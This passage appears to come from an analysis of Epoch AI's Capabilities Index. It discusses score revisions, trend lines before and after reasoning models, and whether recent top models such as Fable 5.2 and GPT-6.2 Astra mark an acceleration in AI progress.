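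The scores also vary by a few points. GPT-6 Astra had 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in November. Epoch had meanwhile changed its statistical method to get better-justified margins of error (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The change shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Epoch's page on Claude Opus 4.5 gives the highest ECI as 173 instead of 174. At 173, the record would be only about four months ahead of the trend and inside the prediction interval.

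The choice of trend matters far more than these revisions. Extending the line for models without reasoning to November 2026 gives about 146. Fable 5.2 was 28 points above that line, or more than four years ahead at the old rate. That is still well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump.

The rate of progress more than doubled with the switch to reasoning models, but the first new model alone was weak evidence of that. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first record on the new trend, scored 136.6 in September 2024. This was about four points above the older trend, or seven and a half months ahead of it, and still inside the 90% interval. Three months later o1 scored 142.7, which was 1.3 years ahead and clearly outside the interval.

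Bogaart and colleagues have the same reservation about Fable 5.2, calling its score just one data point. They also note that AI's growing part in AI research could be speeding up progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. A similar score from a second company makes it less likely that an error in one model's tests explains the result, but two releases so close together can't establish a new yearly rate. The paper behind the index includes a method for detecting accelerations, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the method looks for a single point where the rate changes, while a real acceleration might be more gradual.

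An index of general ability also doesn't predict when a model will be good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A pass mark like this can hide years of improvement, as a forfeit rule does in chess, because a model that narrowly fails gets the same result as one that fails badly.

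If the trend of 14 points a year continues, the trend line will reach 174 in mid-April 2027. If the best models then score only a little above 174, Fable 5.2 arrived early on the old trend. If they are still six or more points above the line, the lead has lasted, and a growing lead would mean that the rate of improvement has increased.
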